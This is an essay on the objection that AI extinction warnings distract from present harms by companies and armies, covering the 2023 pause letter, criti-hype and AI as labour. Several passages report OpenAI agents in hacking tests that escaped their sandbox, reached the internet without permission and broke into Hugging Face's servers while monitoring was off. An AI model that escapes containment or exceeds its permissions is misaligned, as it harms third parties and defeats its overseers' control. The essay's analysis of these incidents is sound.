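# The objection that AI risk talk distracts from corporate exploitation and militarism

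## What the objection says, and what it objects to

Critics have argued since at least 2023 that warnings of human extinction by artificial intelligence distract from the damage that technology companies and armies already do with it. The argument returned to the news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with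 our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed the same day, but President Trump did not. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen".

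The critics were about as quick. On 11 September, Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, had already warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that people who believe the talk of extinction will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. Three days later, Natasha Lennard wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published by the left-wing news site The Intercept, that existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI.

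In its general form, the objection is that companies, police forces and armies already use AI in ways that deprive people of wages, privacy, liberty and sometimes their lives, while talk of human extinction takes up much of the limited attention of legislators, journalists and funders. On this view, such talk also suits the firms that sell AI, because it makes their product look immensely powerful and makes them look like the people who understand it best. It also shifts attention from the harm that matters, which the owners of these systems are already causing, to harm that machines may cause in ten years. Anyone who cares about what AI does to people should therefore talk less about extinction and more about who owns these systems and whom they hurt.

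### Two ways of describing AI

Lennard objects to promises of redemption as well as warnings of extinction, attacking a "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption". The promised redemption usually takes the form of labour. In the labour-supply frame, AI is a new stock of workers that employers can add to their human ones or use to replace them. The frame's best-known phrase is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems, cleverer than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in a single essay. Amodei puts the idea more plainly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which describes AI models "writing most of the code at major AI companies".

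The threat frame describes AI as an agent that may escape control and harm or destroy humanity. Coxon's posts are a pure example, describing "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

The two are more alike than they seem. A country is a workforce, but it can also go to war, and Quartz read the essay with the twelve mentions as a threat assessment. Both frames present the AI as the actor and leave out its owner. This causes much of the critics' irritation and explains why they so often treat the industry's optimists and pessimists as one group.

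### Terms, and who holds the objection

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers that used similar wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A catastrophe that killed millions but left the rest able to recover would not count. Some critics object to the definition itself. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, says in an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI systems already threaten the existence of low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also covers "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others do not matter until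 then. She means the existence of particular people, whereas the definition concerns the species, so the two sides are often arguing about different things.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems and their owners already do. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list many in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American): wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through the software that manages workers, and poorly paid contractors who label traumatic material so that chatbots will not repeat it. Lennard adds data centres and "AI war machines".

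Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people discuss and decide, rather than over what they decide. A company may lose every vote on how it must test its models and still have set the agenda, if the legislature spent the whole session on testing and never discussed data labelers' pay.

Critical theory is social theory that asks whose power an idea or institution serves, with the aim of changing it. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reasons this way when it says that the belief in ever bigger models "lines up neatly with the incentives of Big Tech", since a few firms control most of the computing power and data that bigger models need. But many people who raise the objection are engineers or civil-rights campaigners who would not call themselves critical theorists. Timnit Gebru, perhaps the most prominent of them, is a computer scientist and engineer (Satyanarayana,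 2026, *Timnit Gebru*). Joy Buolamwini, another computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In a passage that Werdmuller (2023) reposted in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she argues that software that wrongly marks people as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians can kill without any superintelligence. Her argument does not depend on a theory of capitalism, so rejecting such a theory does not answer it.

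### Four claims that critics run together

Critics make four claims about warnings of existential threats from AI: the warnings are false, they are insincere, they benefit companies or armies, and they displace other concerns. Only the last is strictly the claim that the warnings distract, and each can be true without the others. A writer in The Nation makes the last three, with companies as the beneficiaries, by calling the turn to existential threats a "sleight-of-hand trick" that shifts the debate and "a marketing strategy".

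Even if Coxon is wrong and AI never comes near to wiping out humanity, the warning may still be honest. Karl Bode, a technology journalist who thinks the whole alarm baseless, writes in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that such researchers "got spooked by their own card tricks". Coxon had no shares to talk up, having left two months before they would have vested, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). The industry did not obviously profit either, since Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm. Nor need a false alarm have drawn attention away from other subjects. Asking who raised the alarm cannot settle whether the danger is real, because that depends on the machines and on what people will do with them.

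In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, by the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, grants that the letter "correctly identifies" several risks, including loss of control. It calls the letter hypocritical because a stop on anything more powerful than OpenAI's best model would let the signers' own companies catch up. No such pause followed, so even if that was the aim, no company gained that advantage. The letter also warned of job losses and misinformation, so it is a poor example of concern about loss of control drawing attention away from other harms. Statements people made before they had a financial stake in AI are better evidence of whether they are sincere.

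A warning can also be true, heartfelt and good for business. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction can double as an advertisement for the technology's power. A chainsaw maker who truthfully warns that the saw will take off a hand has told the customer that it cuts. The customer has not stopped caring about anything else as a result. (Critics sometimes provide the same advertisement for nothing, a habit for which the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word criti-hype.)

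The best source for the distraction claim on its own is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by three Montreal academics and a vice president of Google. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accuse nobody of bad faith, and they allow that extinction by a rogue AI "is not an impossibility", though they think it very unlikely. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so much, and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. They compare rogue AI to a large asteroid, which could end the species. Large asteroids have struck before, yet governments spend little on deflecting them, because a strike is improbable and the money does more good elsewhere. So the distraction claim can hold even for a danger that everyone accepts as real, but only if attention to extinction actually reduces attention to present harms. Richards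 and colleagues say that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" this, but they assume it rather than measure it. They also concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety in general, and if that effect is large, the distraction claim fails.

Lennard keeps these claims further apart than most. She declines to guess what the executives believe and rests her case on how convenient the warnings are. But she then calls September "a suspicious time" for them, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Timing is evidence of motive, which she had just set aside, and Amodei's two reasons could also explain it, since the faster progress and the attacks by OpenAI's agents both date from that summer. The industry's defenders can make the same mistake. Alexander rejects the claim that companies are trying to distract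 the public, chiefly because experts without company ties are just as worried and the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the executives are sincere, but a warning can distract people even if nobody intends it to.

### The quarrel since 2023

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous reprinted the text in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The two frames appear in consecutive sentences, the first about whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and the second about whether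 to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The letter cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper whose title likens language models to parrots that string words together by statistical pattern, without understanding. On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four listed authors, also objected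 to the letter's agenda-setting, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that its "set of priorities" and its account of AI served the interests of the institute's backers.

The next dispute began on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Altman had recently suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe because of new rules there, and Tech Policy Press doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The Nation asked why Altman would resist regulation at all if AI was so dangerous. This is weak evidence that he was insincere. The European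 draft, as Tech Policy Press described it, dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, and a person can fear extinction and still dislike those rules. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI was more comfortable discussing extinction than the issues in the European draft.

In June the scientific journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, which brings AI firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Meanwhile, it said, a real arms race in military AI is already under way. It also argued that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The first argument goes beyond distraction, because it treats fear of AI as a cause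 of the dangerous race. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong.

The dispute flared up again in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. By September 2026 the debate had changed for both sides. Amodei, who now wanted a slowdown, wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because people could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. Some of the critics' early arguments had also become harder to defend. Hanna and Bender had compared chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, without "the ability to reason", which is hard to reconcile with agents that coordinate an attack on other people's computers.

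The distraction claim has never depended on AI being weak. Philip Ball, a science writer, argues in his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the answer to the warnings lies in their framing and has little to do with the probabilities. He says the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Gebru still takes a harder line. On 1 October, two days after Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards, she dismissed the claims of existential risk as overblown. She told the interviewers in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", the bending of regulation towards the interests of the companies it should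 restrain.

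## Warnings of catastrophe as a business strategy

Besides the regulatory capture that Gebru alleges, critics say that warnings of catastrophe can benefit a company even if no law changes. They argue that the warnings make its product seem powerful, which attracts investors, and make its makers seem like the only people able to handle it, which gives them authority over everyone else. In the critics' view, the company can also blame the machine when the product does damage.

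### Danger as an advertisement

Serazio argues that warnings of extinction appeal to investors because they make AI seem powerful. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he reasons, "it can surely handle some work emails". Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, although its business model is still speculative, and in October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public. In Serazio's view, people who invest that much need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history.

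Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, calls warnings of AI catastrophe "criti-hype" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He takes the word from Lee Vinsel, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel's 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* instead criticised academics and journalists who write critically about technology. He argued that they accepted the promoters' picture of extraordinary change but predicted horrors instead of wonders. For example, writers who accused social media companies of steering people's behaviour had believed what the companies told their advertisers. In his view, such critics reinforced the sales pitch and spent their time on problems that nobody had yet. In 2024, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained that progressive academics denounce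 the harms of technology in public and then study whatever is newly fashionable and not yet in wide use.

Seymour applies the word "criti-hype" to the industry's own staff. So does Jones (2026) in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, which defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel, by contrast, explained how an outsider can help a company by accident, which is no reason to think that the company arranged it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, stay closer to Vinsel's meaning. They argue that protesters who fight "AI" as if it were a single creature with a will of its own end up endorsing the companies' picture of it, when the term "AI" covers many unrelated kinds of software.

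It is harder to establish whether the warnings work as advertising. Investment has grown enormously since the warnings of 2023, but the products have also improved enormously, and investors can see that for themselves. The fall in AI stocks during the September alarm is poor evidence that the advertising fails, since shareholders may have feared a slowdown without doubting the technology. Frightening predictions probably influence investors most when they have little other evidence. They had less in 2023 than in 2026, when a fund manager could give the model some work and look at the result.

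### Why tobacco companies never tried it

If warning of danger were good for business, other dangerous industries should have done it too. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with cigarette companies. In December 1953, after scientists had linked smoking to disease, cigarette executives who feared regulation met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They decided to call for more research, because governments leave an industry alone while they wait for better evidence. Oil companies later used a similar strategy on climate change, and nuclear firms have always played down the risk of an accident. AI executives, by contrast, warn unprompted of a danger far worse than any harm scientists have proved their products cause.

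Kayser-Bril calls this strategy radically new. The most likely reason the older industries never used it is that the dangers of their products were not evidence that the products were good. Causing more cancer doesn't make a cigarette more enjoyable, and a meltdown doesn't show that a reactor produces cheap electricity. With AI, the feared harm and the promised benefit come from the same ability. A system that can outwit a bank's security engineers can presumably also do their jobs. Arms manufacturers are in a similar position, and they do advertise the destructive power of their products.

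Cigarette companies also had to worry about lawsuits. Smokers were already dying in 1953, and an admission would have helped their lawyers, whereas nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. Warning of extinction also doesn't lose a company many sales, because a smoker can protect himself by quitting, but a customer who cancels a chatbot subscription is no safer. If this is right, we would expect technology companies to talk freely about distant dangers and carefully about harms that have living victims. As an example of such care, Kayser-Bril cites a March 2026 trial over the design of addictive systems, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued, as the cigarette companies had, that the evidence was too weak to blame the products.

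Kayser-Bril's account of 2023 is less convincing. He writes that politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that the industry's talk of future risks made these look small. He points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, while by September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in between, and officials may have changed their focus because the technology had changed. Kayser-Bril also recalls that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only on paper, to stop a high-speed railway in California. If so, Musk is willing to divert attention, but he did it with an attractive promise, so the episode is not evidence that frightening people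 would work.

### Authority for the people who built it

Specialists gain power when only they understand a danger. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that warnings of catastrophe turn decisions about energy, infrastructure and working conditions into engineering matters, which the public then leaves to industry insiders. A dispute over who should pay for a data centre's electricity seems petty compared with the question of whether anyone can control the AI systems running there.

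In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Philip Ball says that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The last claim has some merit, since people tend to overrate the importance of their own work. But a poor forecasting record is a reason to be unsure what AI will do, and someone who is unsure can't rule out bad outcomes.

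The danger of AI is not by itself an argument for the companies building it, because the obvious response to a machine that might kill everyone is to ban it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, which Phillips (2026) describes with some sympathy in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. No AI company planning to build superintelligence can want its warnings to lead to such a ban.

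A company can use the danger of its technology as an argument for funding only if it also claims that somebody will build the technology anyway. When people ask why anyone would build a machine that has a 10 percent chance of killing them, Seymour answers that "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. This kind of fear helped to justify the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Luccioni and LaCroix find the same reasoning in demands for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that American firms can stay ahead of China. The companies therefore benefit more from the belief that superintelligence is inevitable than from the belief that it is dangerous, and critics of their authority would do better to attack the belief that it is inevitable.

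### Blaming the machine

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Critics suspect AI companies of shifting blame onto their models, and a headline of 22 July, Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), fits that suspicion. Two days later a spokesperson for the company called the break-in "an important moment for AI safety", as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported, though Hugging Face might have preferred a statement about OpenAI's own security.

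Atal Ahmadzai's *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) treats the phrase "going rogue" as the latest version of an old legal shield. The English crown made the East India Company a person in law, American courts later gave corporations constitutional rights, and in his view the owners used both fictions to escape responsibility. AI companies now describe a badly designed product as if it were a sick or unpredictable person. He argues that this lets them avoid explaining their own flawed protocols, excessive ambitions and secrecy. The comparison is imperfect, but the difference supports his argument. Unlike a corporation, a model can't own property or pay damages, so nobody pays if only the model is blamed.

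By the time Ahmadzai wrote in October, however, OpenAI had already explained a good deal about the incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company says that the incident "should never have occurred". It had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products to these tests. Its monitoring system, which would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, was not running on them either. One team had noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI also refers in the document to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Even if no human directed those actions, the company is still responsible for failing to guard against them.

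Casey Newton, a technology journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, had made a similar point in July in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He writes that the attack showed that laboratories are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. He calls the suggestion that OpenAI staged the affair as marketing "ridiculous", because the company took days to notice and law enforcement became involved. He takes more seriously the idea that OpenAI could gain by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' brilliance, but he doubts that the gain would outweigh the drawback of having a product that might attack other companies.

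*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and two colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower and better argument than Ahmadzai's. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were all looking into the incident. The paper warns that if they concentrate on how the model behaved, they may help the company defend itself. It argues that they should look at the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made. This worry is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which lists missing safeguards and missed signals but not who decided to run the tests that way, or whether competition had anything to do with it.

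The word "rogue" has so far given OpenAI little protection. Luccioni and LaCroix call AI an "ontological shield", meaning that people treat it as such a new kind of thing that the ordinary rules on security and product safety seem not to apply. But investigators still looked into OpenAI, and a group sued it in September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." If the courts agree, blaming the machine will have failed as a legal defence, although it may still persuade the public.

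The excuse also conflicts with the claim to authority. A company that says only it can handle superintelligence needs to look competent, and it does not look competent when it explains that its software broke into another firm and nobody noticed for a week. Critics who accuse the industry of using both strategies may well be right about each, but a company that gains more from one can expect to gain less from the other.

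### Intention and function

Seymour has described AI risk warnings in two inconsistent ways. In a post on X that Phillips quotes, he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that the industry had been repeating for more than a decade "as a PR game". In his Jacobin essay of 16 September, he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and that people in technology have made such claims for years. But a PR game is deliberate, and if Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, any profit to the company is a side effect of their belief.

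Investors may welcome a sincere warning of catastrophe, but their approval does not explain why the warning was given, any more than umbrella sales explain rain. The approval would be part of the explanation only if it had somehow helped bring about the warning.

Some critics think companies use these warnings deliberately. Human-IST's *How can society establish hype literacy?* (2025) summarises an essay in which the researchers Jascha Bareis and Andreu Belsunces describe technology hype as "a deliberate project" that often benefits elites. Kayser-Bril says AI executives may have agreed on their strategy at a secret meeting, as the cigarette companies did, but thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. Both versions are claims about what particular people knew and wanted, so they need evidence like the internal papers that came out in court and eventually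 discredited the tobacco industry.

Others say that intention doesn't matter. Serazio counts the warnings as part of the sell, "intentional or not". This makes the argument a functional explanation, one that accounts for something by its useful effects. Marxists have often explained beliefs in this way, for example by saying that religion exists because it keeps workers quiet. The social theorist Jon Elster thought that most such explanations were bad, and in "Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory" (1982) he set out what a good one would need. A pattern of behaviour must have an effect that benefits a group. The people who behave that way must not intend the effect, and the group must not realise that the behaviour causes it. Finally, the effect must keep the behaviour going through a chain of causes that passes through the group. In biology, natural selection provides such a chain: hollow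 bones help a bird to fly, birds that fly well leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit hollow bones. Elster complained that social theorists usually showed only that a belief was useful to the ruling class and assumed the rest.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), replied that this is too much to require at the start. Naturalists before Darwin had good reason to believe that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly, although they could not say how that had come about. They had seen that, across many species, a feature tended to be present where it would be useful. Cohen proposed that social explanations could rest on laws of the same form, in which a certain kind of society comes to hold a certain belief if that belief would benefit it. Someone who has seen the pattern often enough may accept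 the explanation first and look for the mechanism afterwards.

In Cohen's terms, the tobacco comparison tests a proposed law that industries come to warn of catastrophe when the warning would profit them. Tobacco, oil and nuclear firms stood to lose from such warnings and kept quiet, while AI firms stand to gain and speak up. These cases fit the law, but AI is the only positive one, and Meta is an exception within it. Meta needed the public to believe in powerful AI as much as OpenAI did, yet Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, spent years ridiculing the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Companies with much the same interest have held opposite beliefs, which suggests that the interest does not explain very much.

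That leaves Elster's demand for a mechanism, for which the most promising candidate is funding. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, observes that the trillions going into AI both require hype and cause more of it. Suppose that founders who sincerely expect AI to transform or destroy the world raise more money than founders who expect a handy office tool. The believers will then own the biggest laboratories and employ the most researchers, and theirs will be the opinions journalists hear, without anyone having to lie. This would satisfy Elster, because the money the belief attracts keeps the belief in circulation. One could test this by comparing how much otherwise similar companies raised according to what their founders said about catastrophe, controlling for the quality of their models.

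Hiring may have some of the same effect. A young researcher who thinks AI could be the most important event in history has a strong reason to join Anthropic, while one who thinks it is a fancy autocomplete will probably choose another career. The company's staff would therefore be unusually alarmed even if it never encouraged alarm. This is the best argument for Ball's distrust of insiders, although it depends on who applies rather than on how the job changes them. This selection also has no obvious benefit for the company except very committed employees.

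The stories the press chooses may explain why warnings of AI catastrophe spread, but they give no reason to think that the warnings spread because they are useful to business. Jones complains that journalists parrot round numbers such as 10 or 20 percent and seldom ask for evidence, and Kayser-Bril suspects that reporters and politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Both claims are plausible, but newspapers print frightening stories because people read them, and they would do so even if every AI company lost money as a result.

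If laboratories do select for alarmed people, the fact that so many of their staff are alarmed is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Outsiders should give it less weight and look for evidence from people who were not selected this way. Phillips cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned that AI puts banking infrastructure at risk. That risk falls far short of extinction, as Phillips would accept, but Bailey has no AI company to promote, so his warning is hard to read as advertising.

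### Is AI mostly hype?

Many critics don't worry about catastrophe because they think the product is a dud. According to Phillips, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* describes AI as elaborate autocomplete and talk of existential risk as a scam. Seymour argues more philosophically that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, engineers call its trained behaviour a "goal" for convenience, and alarmists then treat this figure of speech as a real cause that could lead the machine to seek power.

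In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls the fear of superintelligence an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power. He bases this claim on the limits of AI systems. He argues that, by 30 November 2025, no AI system had kept improving itself without human help or shown strategic awareness of its own, and no lethal misalignment had proved impossible to correct. He also argues that returns were diminishing, because annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were by then scoring around 90 percent on that exam, so a gain of 16 points was no longer possible.

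Less than eight months after El Louadi's paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws. Seymour's comparison to a thermostat doesn't help much here, because a thermostat doesn't respond to an obstacle by taking control of someone else's system. Whether the agents "really" had goals may be an interesting question, but Platformer's Newton is right that the owner of the servers has more urgent questions.

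The mathematical ability of AI models is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are just autocomplete. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The contest's coordinators graded its written proofs and gave them a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the model could not simply have repeated answers it had seen before.

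Evidence in this field also goes out of date quickly. Luccioni and LaCroix, writing in November 2026, cite a finding by the evaluation group METR from early 2025 that programmers who used AI tools took 19 percent longer over their work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, found that the length of task the best models could complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would grow about sevenfold by November 2026. The two studies measure different things, and a capable model can still slow a programmer down, but the 19 percent figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

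These results rule out the general premise that AI is a confidence trick, and with it any version of the objection that depends on that premise. They don't show that Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is correct, because a system can prove theorems and break into servers without being able, or inclined, to kill everyone. Companies also still exaggerate particular products, and one model's gold medal doesn't help a hospital that has bought a poor diagnostic tool.

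### The left's quarrel over hype

Some writers on the left doubted the premise long before 2026. *Toward AI Realism* (2024), published in the Marxist journal Spectre, mocked "debunkers" for whom AI was "a nothingburger with extra cheese" and asked socialists to learn how the technology works. By September 2026, individual magazines were publishing both sides. The Nation had called the turn to existential threats a sleight-of-hand trick in 2023, but it now published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which advised fear and aggressive regulation. Jacobin published both Seymour's essay and one by Leigh Phillips, who points out that the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips thinks others on the left have drawn the wrong lesson from years of hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

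Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who have a low opinion of the technology, object to the talk of hype for a different reason. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* defines hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't, "a lie of exaggeration". Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim about what the tool can do. But they argue that AI is also a series of political projects, which would continue even if all the exaggeration stopped.

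Their clearest case is a US State Department programme called Catch and Revoke, which uses AI to search social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions the government dislikes. The software certainly makes mistakes, and a critic of hype would say that it doesn't work as advertised. Blix and Glimmer reply that it may work very well for the people who run it. If officials want more deportations, a wrongly flagged student counts as much as a rightly flagged one. If they want foreigners to keep quiet, errors even help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Accuracy would not solve the problem either. A face recognition system that never confused two people would still serve whatever the police wanted to do with it. (They make a similar argument about wages, which a mediocre substitute for a worker can push down as well as a good one.)

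This is also a functional explanation, so Elster would ask what connects the errors to the policy. Blix and Glimmer have an answer for some cases. When immigration agents came to arrest the activist Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa, they learned that he was a permanent resident and, according to Blix and Glimmer, changed their story and arrested him anyway. Going ahead after discovering the mistake is evidence of intention, which is stronger than evidence that an error was convenient, though one arrest can't establish the purpose of a whole programme.

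Blix and Glimmer's claim that AI is inherently unable to tell bullshit from anything else has become hard to defend now that an AI system has written proofs that satisfied the judges of a mathematical Olympiad. Their political argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a government that wants to silence foreigners can do it with a poor model, and more cheaply and on a larger scale with a good one.

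If AI is very capable, Bender and Hanna's charge of a scam fails, but Branko Marcetic's version of the objection holds in part. *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) attributes the harm to overconfidence, which has led armies and hospitals to rely on tools that are not ready. This is a good argument wherever the tools are still unreliable, but it gives no reason to object once they work, even though a working weapon may be worse than an unreliable one.

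If the product really is as powerful as the warnings suggest, its danger may still advertise it, but investors who believe the warnings have not been fooled, and the complaint has to be about who will own it. Blame transfer becomes a more serious problem, because systems that do more without instructions will give their owners more occasions to say that no human directed them. Authority also becomes a more pressing issue, since the few companies that control such systems would have a great deal of real power as well as their reputation. Garrison Lovely also connects AI risk to corporate power in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), but he starts from the risk. He thinks that the existential risks are real, and that managing them will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry.

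## AI as a supply of workers

Companies that sell AI have begun to advertise it in the language of recruitment. When OpenAI (2026) launched a platform called Frontier in February, it told businesses that they could "hire AI coworkers". Firms train new staff, give them feedback and decide which systems each person may open. OpenAI reasoned that software agents need the same things, so Frontier gives each agent an identity, a set of permissions and a memory of past work. HP, Oracle and Uber were among the first customers. The comparison with staff is partly salesmanship, but it also describes how people use the product. They can give an agent a whole task and let it work out the steps, instead of entering one instruction at a time as they would in a spreadsheet.

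Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that introduced his "country of geniuses", also resembles a job description. The system can spend days or weeks on a task, completing it "in the way a smart employee would", and can work in every way that a person at a remote computer can. Amodei then treats intelligence as economists treat labour, land and capital, by asking how much one more unit of it would add. A laboratory that is short of data may gain little from more geniuses, just as an air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. In biology, though, he expects a great deal from a "virtual biologist" that would manage people, telling them which experiments to run as a professor tells graduate students.

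In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to contribute as much. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could increase the number of equally able AI researchers 25-fold every year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human rate, hence their claim that AI "cognitive labour" is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once AI research effort matches human research effort, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

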